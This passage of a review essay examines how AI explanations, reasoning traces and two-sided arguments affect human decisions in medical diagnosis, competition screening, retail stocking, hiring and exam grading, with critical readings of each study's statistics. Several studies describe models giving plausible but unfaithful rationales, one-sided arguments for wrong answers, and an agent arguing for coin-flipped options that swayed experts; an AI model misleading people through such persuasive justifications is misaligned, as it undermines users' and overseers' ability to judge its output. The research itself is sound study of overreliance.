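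The list did badly even though it contained the right answer in 16 cases. Its second item was right in three of the seven cases where its first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they missed ones that were. If radiologists tended to trust the first item, that would explain both. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some of the list's mistakes, such as carcinoma instead of melanoma, were close to the right diagnosis and easy to accept.

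A bigger problem is that the formats changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a short answer, and in three more than when it gave a list, judged by the first diagnosis listed. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists were still more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer (p = 0.016). But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where help mattered most. Those are also the cases where the formats gave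 different diagnoses, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better explanations rather than more accurate diagnoses.

With only 23 to 30 radiologists per group, one group may also have been more skilled than another by chance. After adjustment for experience and computer skills, the advantage over no AI was 15.1 points. The paper also reports that the advantages over the short answer and the list shrank to 7.0 and 3.9 points and were no longer significant. But these two figures look mislabeled, because they fit much better as the gains of the short-answer and list groups over no AI.

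### Why the results differ

In the two studies, lay people and radiologists both accepted good advice more often when it came with text or reasoning. Text also seems to have led lay people to accept more bad advice, but the radiologists rejected as much bad advice with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer.

Expertise is the obvious explanation. Xu argues in Zewe's article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI's reasons against it, while a lay person uses those reasons to form an opinion. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a study of 76 dermatologists, fits this account. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone. The benefit was small, and only 34 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations,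 while 20 were less accurate and 22 showed no change.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from a wrong machine, though. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Here is how often the radiologists rated mammograms correctly:

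| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers lost 37 points, more than the lay people lost with text. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, because the mammogram study compares right suggestions with wrong ones and the skin study compares advice with no advice. But these readers' accuracy had plenty of room to fall, unlike that of the primary care physicians, so the result is a better test of whether expertise protects against wrong advice. Expertise helped a good deal, but the very experienced readers still missed about half of the AI's errors.

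Expertise also can't explain why text was the least helpful display for one group of doctors and the most helpful format for another. Unlike the primary care physicians, the radiologists were working within their specialty, so relevant knowledge may matter more than a medical degree. But general radiologists and specialists showed a similar pattern in the radiology study.

A second possible reason is that the radiologists could check more of what they read. GPT-4's reasoning about the patient with the eye tumor mostly cites facts from the written case, such as her long-standing blindness and the masses in her liver. A radiologist can quickly confirm these facts, then judge whether they support the diagnosis. The skin text cites features of a photograph that the reader has to interpret. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people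 defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

GPT-4 also produced its reasoning and its diagnosis together, whereas GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis that another system had already made. Whenever GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, its explanation also contained an error that a careful reader could find. Spitzer and colleagues point out that GPT-4's reasoning may still be unfaithful.

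Physicians may still be misled by a model's wrong answer even when they can check its reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and finally saw its reasoning. Misleading answers tended to keep the physicians from improving or made them less accurate, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this. The estimates are extremely imprecise, and the reasoning might have helped more if the physicians had read it before the answer.

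The AI's overall accuracy does little to explain the contrast, since it was right in 65% to 80% of the radiology cases and about 80% of the skin cases. Xu and colleagues, unlike the radiology researchers, kept the accuracy the same for all four displays, so only the explanation changed. Their comparison of displays is therefore cleaner, although the radiology study found a more impressive effect.

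The tasks also measured different things. When there are only two possible answers, a lay person who rejects a wrong prediction is automatically right. But a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to think of the correct one, so her accuracy can stay low even if she spots every mistake the AI makes. For the same reason, the physicians' accuracy in the skin study is a poor measure of how often they believed the AI.

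Neither study closely resembles a consultation. The skin images came without a medical history, and the radiology cases came with the relevant facts already selected, like the letters to "The Ethicist". The radiologists had no time limit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks of this kind, in which the doctor doesn't have to decide what to ask next.

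For lay people, the largest difference from real life may be what happens after the answer. Columbia DBMI's article describes patients who arrive at an appointment convinced of a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, which the doctor then has to argue them out of. That wastes time, but a doctor still examines them, whereas someone who reads a persuasive explanation of why her melanoma is harmless may never make an appointment.

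## Explanations at work: screening competition entries and stocking shops

No test can show whether a health project deserved to reach the next round of a competition, the way a biopsy can show whether an AI was right about a mole. Researchers who study explanations in such work therefore have to define a good decision before they can ask whether explanations lead to more good decisions.

MIT Solve, a platform that supports ventures with a social purpose, ran a Global Health Equity Challenge in 2024. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues turned its first round into a field experiment, an experiment conducted during real work rather than on an invented task. The screeners were 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community. The "experts" were people who worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve, so they did not necessarily have medical knowledge.

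Screeners decided whether each of 48 entries met the minimum standard for the next round. Their scoring form mixed objective criteria, which they could check against facts, with subjective ones that called for personal judgment. They judged entries without AI help, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with both a recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these conditions, on randomly chosen entries, and together they made 3,002 decisions.

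Lane and colleagues describe the rationales as plausible narratives, not as accounts of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The experiment therefore tests how they affect people's decisions, whether or not the rationales are faithful.

### How the conclusions changed

In the first version of the paper, from 2024, screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. A rationale made no detectable difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective grounds. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

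Rejecting more entries is rigorous only if the extra rejections are right. The paper warned that persuasive rationales could lead people to accept a recommendation uncritically. Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary for executives, *The Future of Decision-Making*, was less cautious, and presented AI as a source of rigor and the rationales as particularly effective.

It proposed skill in questioning and using AI advice as the remedy. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), a conference version of the study, made the same recommendation. The evidence was that screeners who clicked more while considering an objective fail recommendation were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. This is weak support, because someone who already disagrees with a recommendation has a reason to click around for evidence against it.

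In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. They also saw signs that rationales might lead screeners to reject promising but unconventional entries.

The 2026 version is even less favorable. Its abstract, in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* announcement of Ayoubi's 3 November talk, compares decisions with the verdicts of independent experts. By this measure, recommendations improved decisions only when given without rationales, although screeners followed those with rationales more. Since the abstracts describe the same 228 people and 48 entries, the change since 2025 probably comes from a new benchmark or analysis, not new data.

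Bare advice beat no advice and explained advice did not, but this does not by itself show that explained advice was worse than bare advice. The difference between them could be small or uncertain, and the 2025 version described the result only as a lack of improvement. Some of the coverage suggests a broader finding. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, writes that explained recommendations may lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones.

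### Following the AI when it says no

According to the 2026 abstract, rationales failed to help because screeners disproportionately followed recommendations to reject. This led to more false negatives (entries that screeners rejected but the experts would have advanced) and fewer "productive overrides", in which a screener spots a mistaken recommendation and goes against it. The abstract gives no rate for these overrides, so the size of the drop is unclear.

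For example, suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 60 entries, and the experts agree about 40 of them but would have advanced the other 20.

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Weak entries that screeners reject | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Good entries that screeners reject (false negatives) | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Good entries that screeners save (productive overrides) | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
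| Recommendations that screeners follow | 40 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Decisions that match the experts' | 44 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

With the rationale, screening rejects four more weak entries but also six more good ones. Accuracy hardly changes, but the mix of errors does. This matters in a first round because a weak entry that gets through will face more judges, while a good one that is rejected is out of the competition. A bank looking for fraud might prefer the results in the second column.

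The only agreement rates in the coverage come from a consultancy's blog post, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, so they deserve some caution. It reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions. Screeners working without AI matched its recommendations 54% of the time without seeing them. If these figures are right, the recommendation itself accounted for most of the increase in agreement, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

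Okoone also reports that the researchers suspect a negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Another reasonable guess is that rejecting an entry is easier to defend than taking a chance on it, and screeners can cite the rationale as their defense. It would take another experiment to separate the two explanations.

### Four experts as the right answer

On subjective criteria, the benchmark is other people's judgment. According to Okoone, four experts provided it. A "false negative" is therefore an entry that a small panel liked and a screener didn't, and no one yet knows whether the project would have improved anyone's health. Lane and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of their paper that the quality of creative work is often hard to measure even after someone has put it into practice.

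The comparison between conditions can be fair even if the expert panel makes mistakes. Screeners received entries at random, so expert errors unrelated to GPT-4's recommendation make real differences harder to detect but don't bias the comparison toward any condition.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 and the panel may share the same tastes. If both are too easily impressed by well-written applications, screeners who follow GPT-4 would match the panel more often without choosing better projects, and some of the apparent benefit of recommendations without rationales would not be real. Shared taste would less easily explain why adding rationales brought no improvement even though it made people follow GPT-4 more, so in that respect the finding about rationales is more secure than the finding about recommendations.

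### Stocking shops

Shops provide a more objective measure, because a company can count what it sells. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

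For half of the decisions, the employees received advice from an interpretable model, one they could understand, which took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model they could not understand, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The employees accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often.

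The simple model's method is easy to show with invented figures. If a store sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in three successive weeks, and the weights are 20%, 30% and 50%, the model expects (0.2 × 10) + (0.3 × 12) + (0.5 × 20) = 15.6 sales. An employee who sees this calculation can object that last week was unusual and send 12 handbags instead, but she can't make a similar objection to a model whose calculation is hidden from her.

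DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, and found what they call overconfident troubleshooting. Employees made up stories to connect the model's inputs with its advice, decided they understood the situation better than the model, and overruled it. Brown reports that where the two models performed about equally well, these overrides led to more empty shelves, lower sales and lower revenue, but gives no percentages.

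The interviews revealed a second cause. Respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and employees who were unsure what to do took this as a reason to trust it. The researchers attribute the result to the combination of the two causes. The study is therefore a poor test of interpretability alone, because the models also differed in who had worked on them and how much data they used. They may also have erred on different products, despite similar average performance. A cleaner experiment would have hidden the simple model's formula from half the employees.

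Explanations made screeners at MIT Solve more compliant, and they relied on the AI too much, whereas an understandable model made employees at Tapestry less compliant, and they relied on it too little. These results are compatible because the screeners read finished arguments for a conclusion, while the employees saw the model's actual method, an average of three weeks' sales, and could easily notice what it ignored.

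### Knowledge the AI doesn't have

The employees who overruled the simple model may have relied too heavily on what they knew about their stores. People can also rely too little on what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an online experiment from November 2025 that gave people a useful fact the AI lacked and tested whether showing the AI's reasoning affected how they used that fact.

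The 752 participants played hiring managers, and about 61% had some real hiring experience. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates, earning $0.075 for each correct answer. A formula determined who was worth hiring, so every decision had a right answer. Leaving out a constant, the formula was:

Score = (1 × education) + (1.2 × experience) + (1.5 × personality fit)

Each factor had a score from 1 to 5. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw personality fit, the most heavily weighted factor, and knew that the AI did not. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Depending on the group, the recommendation came with no reasoning, one line or three lines.

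In one example, the AI advised against a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a 4 for education. This plausible argument leaves out personality fit, which could reverse the ranking. The candidate would score 1 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 12.1 with a fit of 5, while the better-educated person would score only 4 + 3.6 + 1.5 = 9.1 with a fit of 1. Only the participant could know whether the comparison held.

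| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant also knows personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy after learning personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Every group improved by using the extra fact, but participants who saw reasoning stuck more closely to the AI's advice and improved less than those who saw none. The difference in improvement was statistically significant for both brief (p = 0.042) and extensive reasoning (p = 0.002). Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement with the AI as higher trust, though agreement measures reliance.

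The shortfall of 3.2 points is small, about two-thirds of one decision in 20. Part of it may also be because accuracy had less room to improve later. The researchers say that reasoning had already improved it modestly while participants and the AI had the same information. The agreement figures are stronger evidence that reasoning made people stick to the AI's advice.

The displayed reasoning was also tidier than what a model normally produces. The researchers had a model rewrite it, asking for an extensive version with three reasons for the final decision and a brief version with an unambiguous decision. They had argued that reasoning might help people judge an AI because it contains signs of doubt and inconsistency, but these instructions would have removed many of those signs. The results therefore apply better to the polished summaries that chatbots often display than to raw reasoning.

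Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, as Xu and colleagues recommend for doctors. This precaution evidently didn't prevent the problem, and it's impossible to tell whether it reduced the problem because no group saw the AI's answer first.

Explanations can also help people use private knowledge. If an explanation shows that the AI ignored personality fit, a manager knows to consider it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people make lending decisions with an AI's predictions. The participants undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and improved their accuracy. Chen's participants already knew which fact was missing, so the reasoning could not help them in this way and could only support a conclusion that left that fact out.

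### Measuring influence without a right answer

Field experiments include conditions that a laboratory usually removes, such as colleagues' opinions, old habits and consequences for the business. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) studied explanations of investment advice on a real platform and concluded that they do not reliably make people follow the advice. With or without explanations, phone users accepted recommendations more often than desktop users, and first-time users more often than returning users, though these comparisons weren't randomized.

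The field lacks Chen's formula. Even Tapestry's sales figures are incomplete, because a store that sells out of a handbag records how many it sold, not how many it could have sold.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measure influence instead of accuracy, so they don't need a right answer. They asked 50 specialists in working out causes from data to analyze a policy with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue it. Several steps had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. On four analytical decisions, the specialists matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance (17 points, p = 0.069).

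This method shows what swayed the specialists, so researchers can check the specialists' own explanations. When they justified their choices afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The method can't show whether the specialists chose badly, because both options were defensible, or how much the agent's arguments mattered, because everyone received them. MIT Solve could hardly have used it, since real applicants would have failed by chance.

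## Exam answers explained from one side or from both

The agent that swayed those specialists argued honestly, but only ever for one option. An obvious remedy is to give people both the case for an answer and the case against it. Exam questions are useful for testing this because, unlike MIT Solve's entries, they have right answers. Hard questions also recreate a common situation, in which readers can follow an argument for an answer they couldn't have worked out themselves.

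In an experiment from May 2026, online participants judged an AI's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems and said whether the AI's answer to each was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment, which gave them a reason to read carefully. There were five groups of about 25 people, and besides the question and the AI's answer they saw:

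- Nothing else.
- The full reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote while working toward its answer.
- A summary of the trace in under 250 words.
- An argument for the answer. The researchers told a model to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
- Reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, up to 250 words each.

One problem was to evaluate an integral, and the AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or get a sign wrong and end up with π²/4 + 2, another of the four options. The AI had made no mistakes, so the argument included only ones that a person could make.

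### What people accepted

In the table, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Precision can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% | 53.8% |
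| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59% | 60.4% |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". They say that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that only it reduced false trust, meaning trust in wrong answers.

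The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Because half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted should equal 1 + recall − (2 × accuracy). For the answer alone, this gives 1 + 0.604 − 1.076 = 0.528, or 53% instead of the published 54.2%. For the summary, it gives 54% instead of 51%. These small discrepancies affect the researchers' claim that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with the answer alone. By the rates in the table, the summary group also did so, and the trace group just barely did, but neither did by the rates calculated from accuracy.

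### Is the two-sided argument really better?

A simple measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones is the share of right answers they accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. The difference was 6 points with the answer alone, 16 with the one-sided argument, and 21 with either arguments on both sides or the full trace. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same number of wrong ones, so it seems wrong to call the trace uninformative.

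The differences may also be chance. With about 200 judgments per group, the standard error of the gap in accuracy between the two-sided group and the answer-only group is:

√((0.538 × 0.462 ÷ 200) + (0.604 × 0.396 ÷ 200)) ≈ 0.049

The gap is 6.6 percentage points, or 1.3 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +16 points. The result for wrong answers is even weaker, because each group judged only about 100 of them. The two-sided group accepted wrong answers 7.3 percentage points less often than the answer-only group (one standard error) and 11.1 points less often than the one-sided group (1.6 standard errors).

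The clearest difference in the table is that the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points over the answer alone. That is 2.2 standard errors, but one gap of that size is not very surprising among so many possible comparisons. All these calculations also treat the judgments as independent, but each person made eight of them and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so the true uncertainty is larger.

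Two-sided arguments may still work. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for both sides. They accepted 57% of answers overall, the same as when they saw the answer alone, so the arguments didn't simply make them more suspicious of everything. But the experiment was too small to establish a benefit, and its accuracy results give no reason to prefer two-sided arguments to the trace.

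### What a larger study would need

If the true effect on wrong answers is the observed 7.3 points, a study would need about 730 judgments of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. At four judgments per person, that is 183 people per group. If judgments by the same person are slightly correlated, say at 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (3 × 0.1) = 1.3, to about 240 people per group, nearly ten times as many as in the experiment.

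The study would need many more problems as well as more people, because with only four shared problems, one unusually good argument could skew the result. The analysis would also need to allow for differences between problems.

Two further groups would help explain any benefit of the two-sided text. That text could be twice as long as the one-sided text, and it hedged more, since its instructions were to explain why the answer "might" be correct. Giving one group a longer, hedged argument for the answer would show whether length or tone was responsible. Giving another group only the argument against the answer would show whether people need both sides or just a reason to doubt.

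Few people would use an AI that is wrong half the time. Compared with the one-sided argument, the two-sided version reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and of right answers by 6.3. If people kept responding this way, the two-sided version would give better average accuracy only while the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. At that level, someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would do slightly better than either group.

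### Earlier tests of arguing both sides

The same trade-off appeared in an older experiment with weaker models. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people, in five groups of 16, judge whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. Explanations from GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 78% of the time. People who read a one-sided explanation judged 87% of claims correctly when it was right, compared with 61% for people without help, but only 35% when it was wrong, compared with 49% for people without help.

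Another group read GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim, without a verdict. This reduced overreliance, but on claims where the one-sided explanation was right, accuracy was 73%, compared with 87% for people who read that explanation. Overall, Si and colleagues found the two-sided version no better than passages from Wikipedia, which took people two and a half times as long to use as a one-sided explanation.

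Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a larger test with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it freely, and half went straight to the chat. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, though it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

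Two-sided formats look better when they are compared with a weaker alternative. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after hearing from a single AI adviser. The single adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong half the time, like the AI in the exam experiment. An ordinary assistant argues for the answer it has produced, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues deliberately used that kind of assistant as the comparison, which is a harder test for two-sided formats.

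Researchers can't save money by testing such formats on AI judges instead, mainly because weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate as humans do. In one comparison from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges that began with mostly right answers improved slightly after a debate, from 91% to 93% correct, while those that began with mostly wrong answers fell from 13% to 8%.

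### Why the other side might help

A capable model can write a good argument for almost anything, so a good argument for an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and it can produce a convincing case for 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones (the figures are invented). The chance that an answer with a convincing case is right is then:

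0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

The reader has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the model also argues against each answer, and that this case is convincing for 60% of the wrong answers but only 30% of the right ones. If the reader finds the case for an answer convincing and the case against it weak, the chance that the answer is right becomes:

(0.9 × 0.7) ÷ ((0.9 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.4)) = 66%

If she finds both convincing, the chance is only 36%. (This assumes that the quality of one argument doesn't depend on the quality of the other.)

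Explaining an answer from both sides helps only if readers can notice that right answers are harder to argue against than wrong ones. One claim in Si and colleagues' study was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. This is true, and GPT-3.5 could only argue against it with absurd points. It wrote that proposals for future missions meant that more than one spacecraft had already been there, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A reader can reject the second point without knowing any astronomy. The argument against π²/4 − 2 is harder to dismiss. A reader who can't do the integral may notice that the argument contains only hypothetical mistakes, or may just become less sure. A better writer than GPT-3.5 might also argue more plausibly against the Neptune claim, and the opposing argument would then be less useful to the reader.

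Seeing both arguments may also make readers less biased. People tend to favor information that supports what they already believe, and someone who has just seen an answer may read the reasons in search of confirmation. Recchia and colleagues added the second argument to counter this bias, citing research from 1984 which found that explicitly considering the alternative can reduce it. Being able to compare two arguments may also help, since Kanaan's raters and Sharma's participants both found comparing easier than judging one argument in isolation.

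Arguments on both sides don't give the reader any independent facts. In a fact-checking study from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations didn't increase overreliance compared with no explanation, and participants often used the underlying evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Such evidence, where it exists, is probably more useful than a second argument from the same model. For an exam problem, the nearest equivalent may be the trace, since it contains the working that led to the answer.

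### Not the same as a trade-off

Two-sided arguments resemble trade-off explanations, but they don't report how a system weighed anything. The robot that took the detour accepted a five-minute delay to avoid collisions, but the AI that answered π²/4 − 2 made no such trade-off. A model wrote the reasons for and against that answer afterward, as instructed, and could have written the same ones if the answer had been a lucky guess.

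A two-sided argument is only a justification, so the right test is whether it helps readers judge better. A trade-off explanation also has to be faithful to how the model made its decision.

The difference matters most when a reader could mistake one for the other. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the program might benefit from arguments for and against refusing an applicant, even if the program never used them. If the bank then copied those arguments into the refusal letter, the applicant would naturally assume they were the reasons for the refusal, and she might pay off a debt that had played no part in it.

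Trade-off explanations also differ from two-sided arguments in that the reader can dispute the weights behind the verdict. A two-sided argument has no weights, so the reader has to decide which side is stronger, and someone who can't solve the problem may be unable to do that.

### Probabilities instead of reasons

An AI system can also express doubt by giving the probability of each possible answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared these probabilities with written explanations in two kinds of task.

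They began with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

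In the next study, groups of 20 people each solved ten puzzles, with an AI that was wrong on four of them. People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. To correct an error, a person had to reject the AI's answer and also find the right one. A third study repeated the comparison with logic questions of the kind in the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and there explanations did better:

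| | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

An earlier version of the paper described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations could raise people's confidence and reliance on the AI while sometimes undermining their performance. The August 2026 revision withdrew the stronger claim. It reports that differences in error correction on the puzzles were not statistically significant (p = .055 across all four groups with AI help), and that no form of support clearly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.

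The revision's caution is justified, although a p-value so close to the threshold doesn't show that the formats were equal either. People corrected about 13 of 80 errors with explanations and about 30 of 80 with probabilities. A more serious problem is that the two groups saw answers from different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations in one group, and a specialized network called DCNet supplied the answers and probabilities in the other. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

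The LSAT study avoids this problem because the same model, ChatGPT-5, supplied the answers, the explanations and the probabilities. People who saw its explanations were the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%. The gain in accuracy is large, but the evidence on error correction needs checking, because the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, which is unlikely unless someone copied a line.

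Cohen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the reversal. On the LSAT questions, the model usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right, so the probabilities were little help in finding errors. On the puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out and followed accuracy more closely. The researchers also tried a rule that accepted the model's answer when its top probability was much higher than the second and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been 69.5% accurate, better than any group, but they devised and tested it on answers they had already collected.

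A statement of confidence can do harm when it doesn't match accuracy, because people respond to it anyway. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to an AI's reasoning, saying that the AI was either confident or unsure. Their 68 participants accepted the AI's answer 96% of the time after the confident sentence and 84% after the unsure one. Planting an error in the reasoning made a smaller difference and lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%.

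### The formats people prefer

Some participants in that study asked for reasoning in separate steps, so they could see where it went wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people find errors in reasoning presented in six formats. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in each format, kept only the problems where all six answers were right, and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the errors and later chose the format that had helped them most.

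The six included a short direct answer and a vote among several attempts, which few people liked. These are the results for the other four:

| Format | Chose it as most helpful | False alarms on correct reasoning | Pointed to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 of 50 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| A plan, then its execution | 13 of 50 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 of 50 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
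| A general template, then its application | 7 of 50 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

The last column counts only cases where someone had pointed to a step in a solution with a planted error.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats, while plain steps are better for checking. The claim about checking is fairly convincing, at least when plain steps are compared with the plan and the template. People given plain steps found the error almost every time, and the gap between 21 in 22 and 12 in 21 is too large to be due to luck alone. Part of the gap may be due to differences in the errors, though. For one of the three kinds of problem, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so people weren't searching the same mix of problems in each format.

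The preference is much less certain. The plan beat plain steps by two votes, and plain steps tied with the smaller questions. Plain steps came first in the survey, with 16 votes, as the format that made errors easiest to detect. The difference in false alarms that the researchers stress is three extra mistakes in about 25 attempts.

The exam experiment has a clearer example of people liking a format for the wrong reason. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, 72% of the two-sided ones and 57% of the full traces. Yet only the traces were text the AI had written while working out its answer. The one-sided arguments came from a model that had only been told which answer to defend.

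## Average effects across studies and what changes them

The exam experiment had about 25 people per group, and many other experiments on explanations are not much larger. A small study can find a benefit or harm by chance, so it helps to combine the results of many. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) does this in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research.

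Haag searched three databases, followed up citations, and ended with 33 studies from 27 papers. In all of them, people made classifications that had a right answer, such as whether a borrower would repay. The explanations pointed to influential features, showed similar cases, or described changes that would or would not have altered the output. Comparison groups worked either without AI or with AI advice but no explanation.

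### A small average gain

A pooled effect size averages the studies' results, giving more weight to more precise studies. Haag expressed each result in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary.

| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

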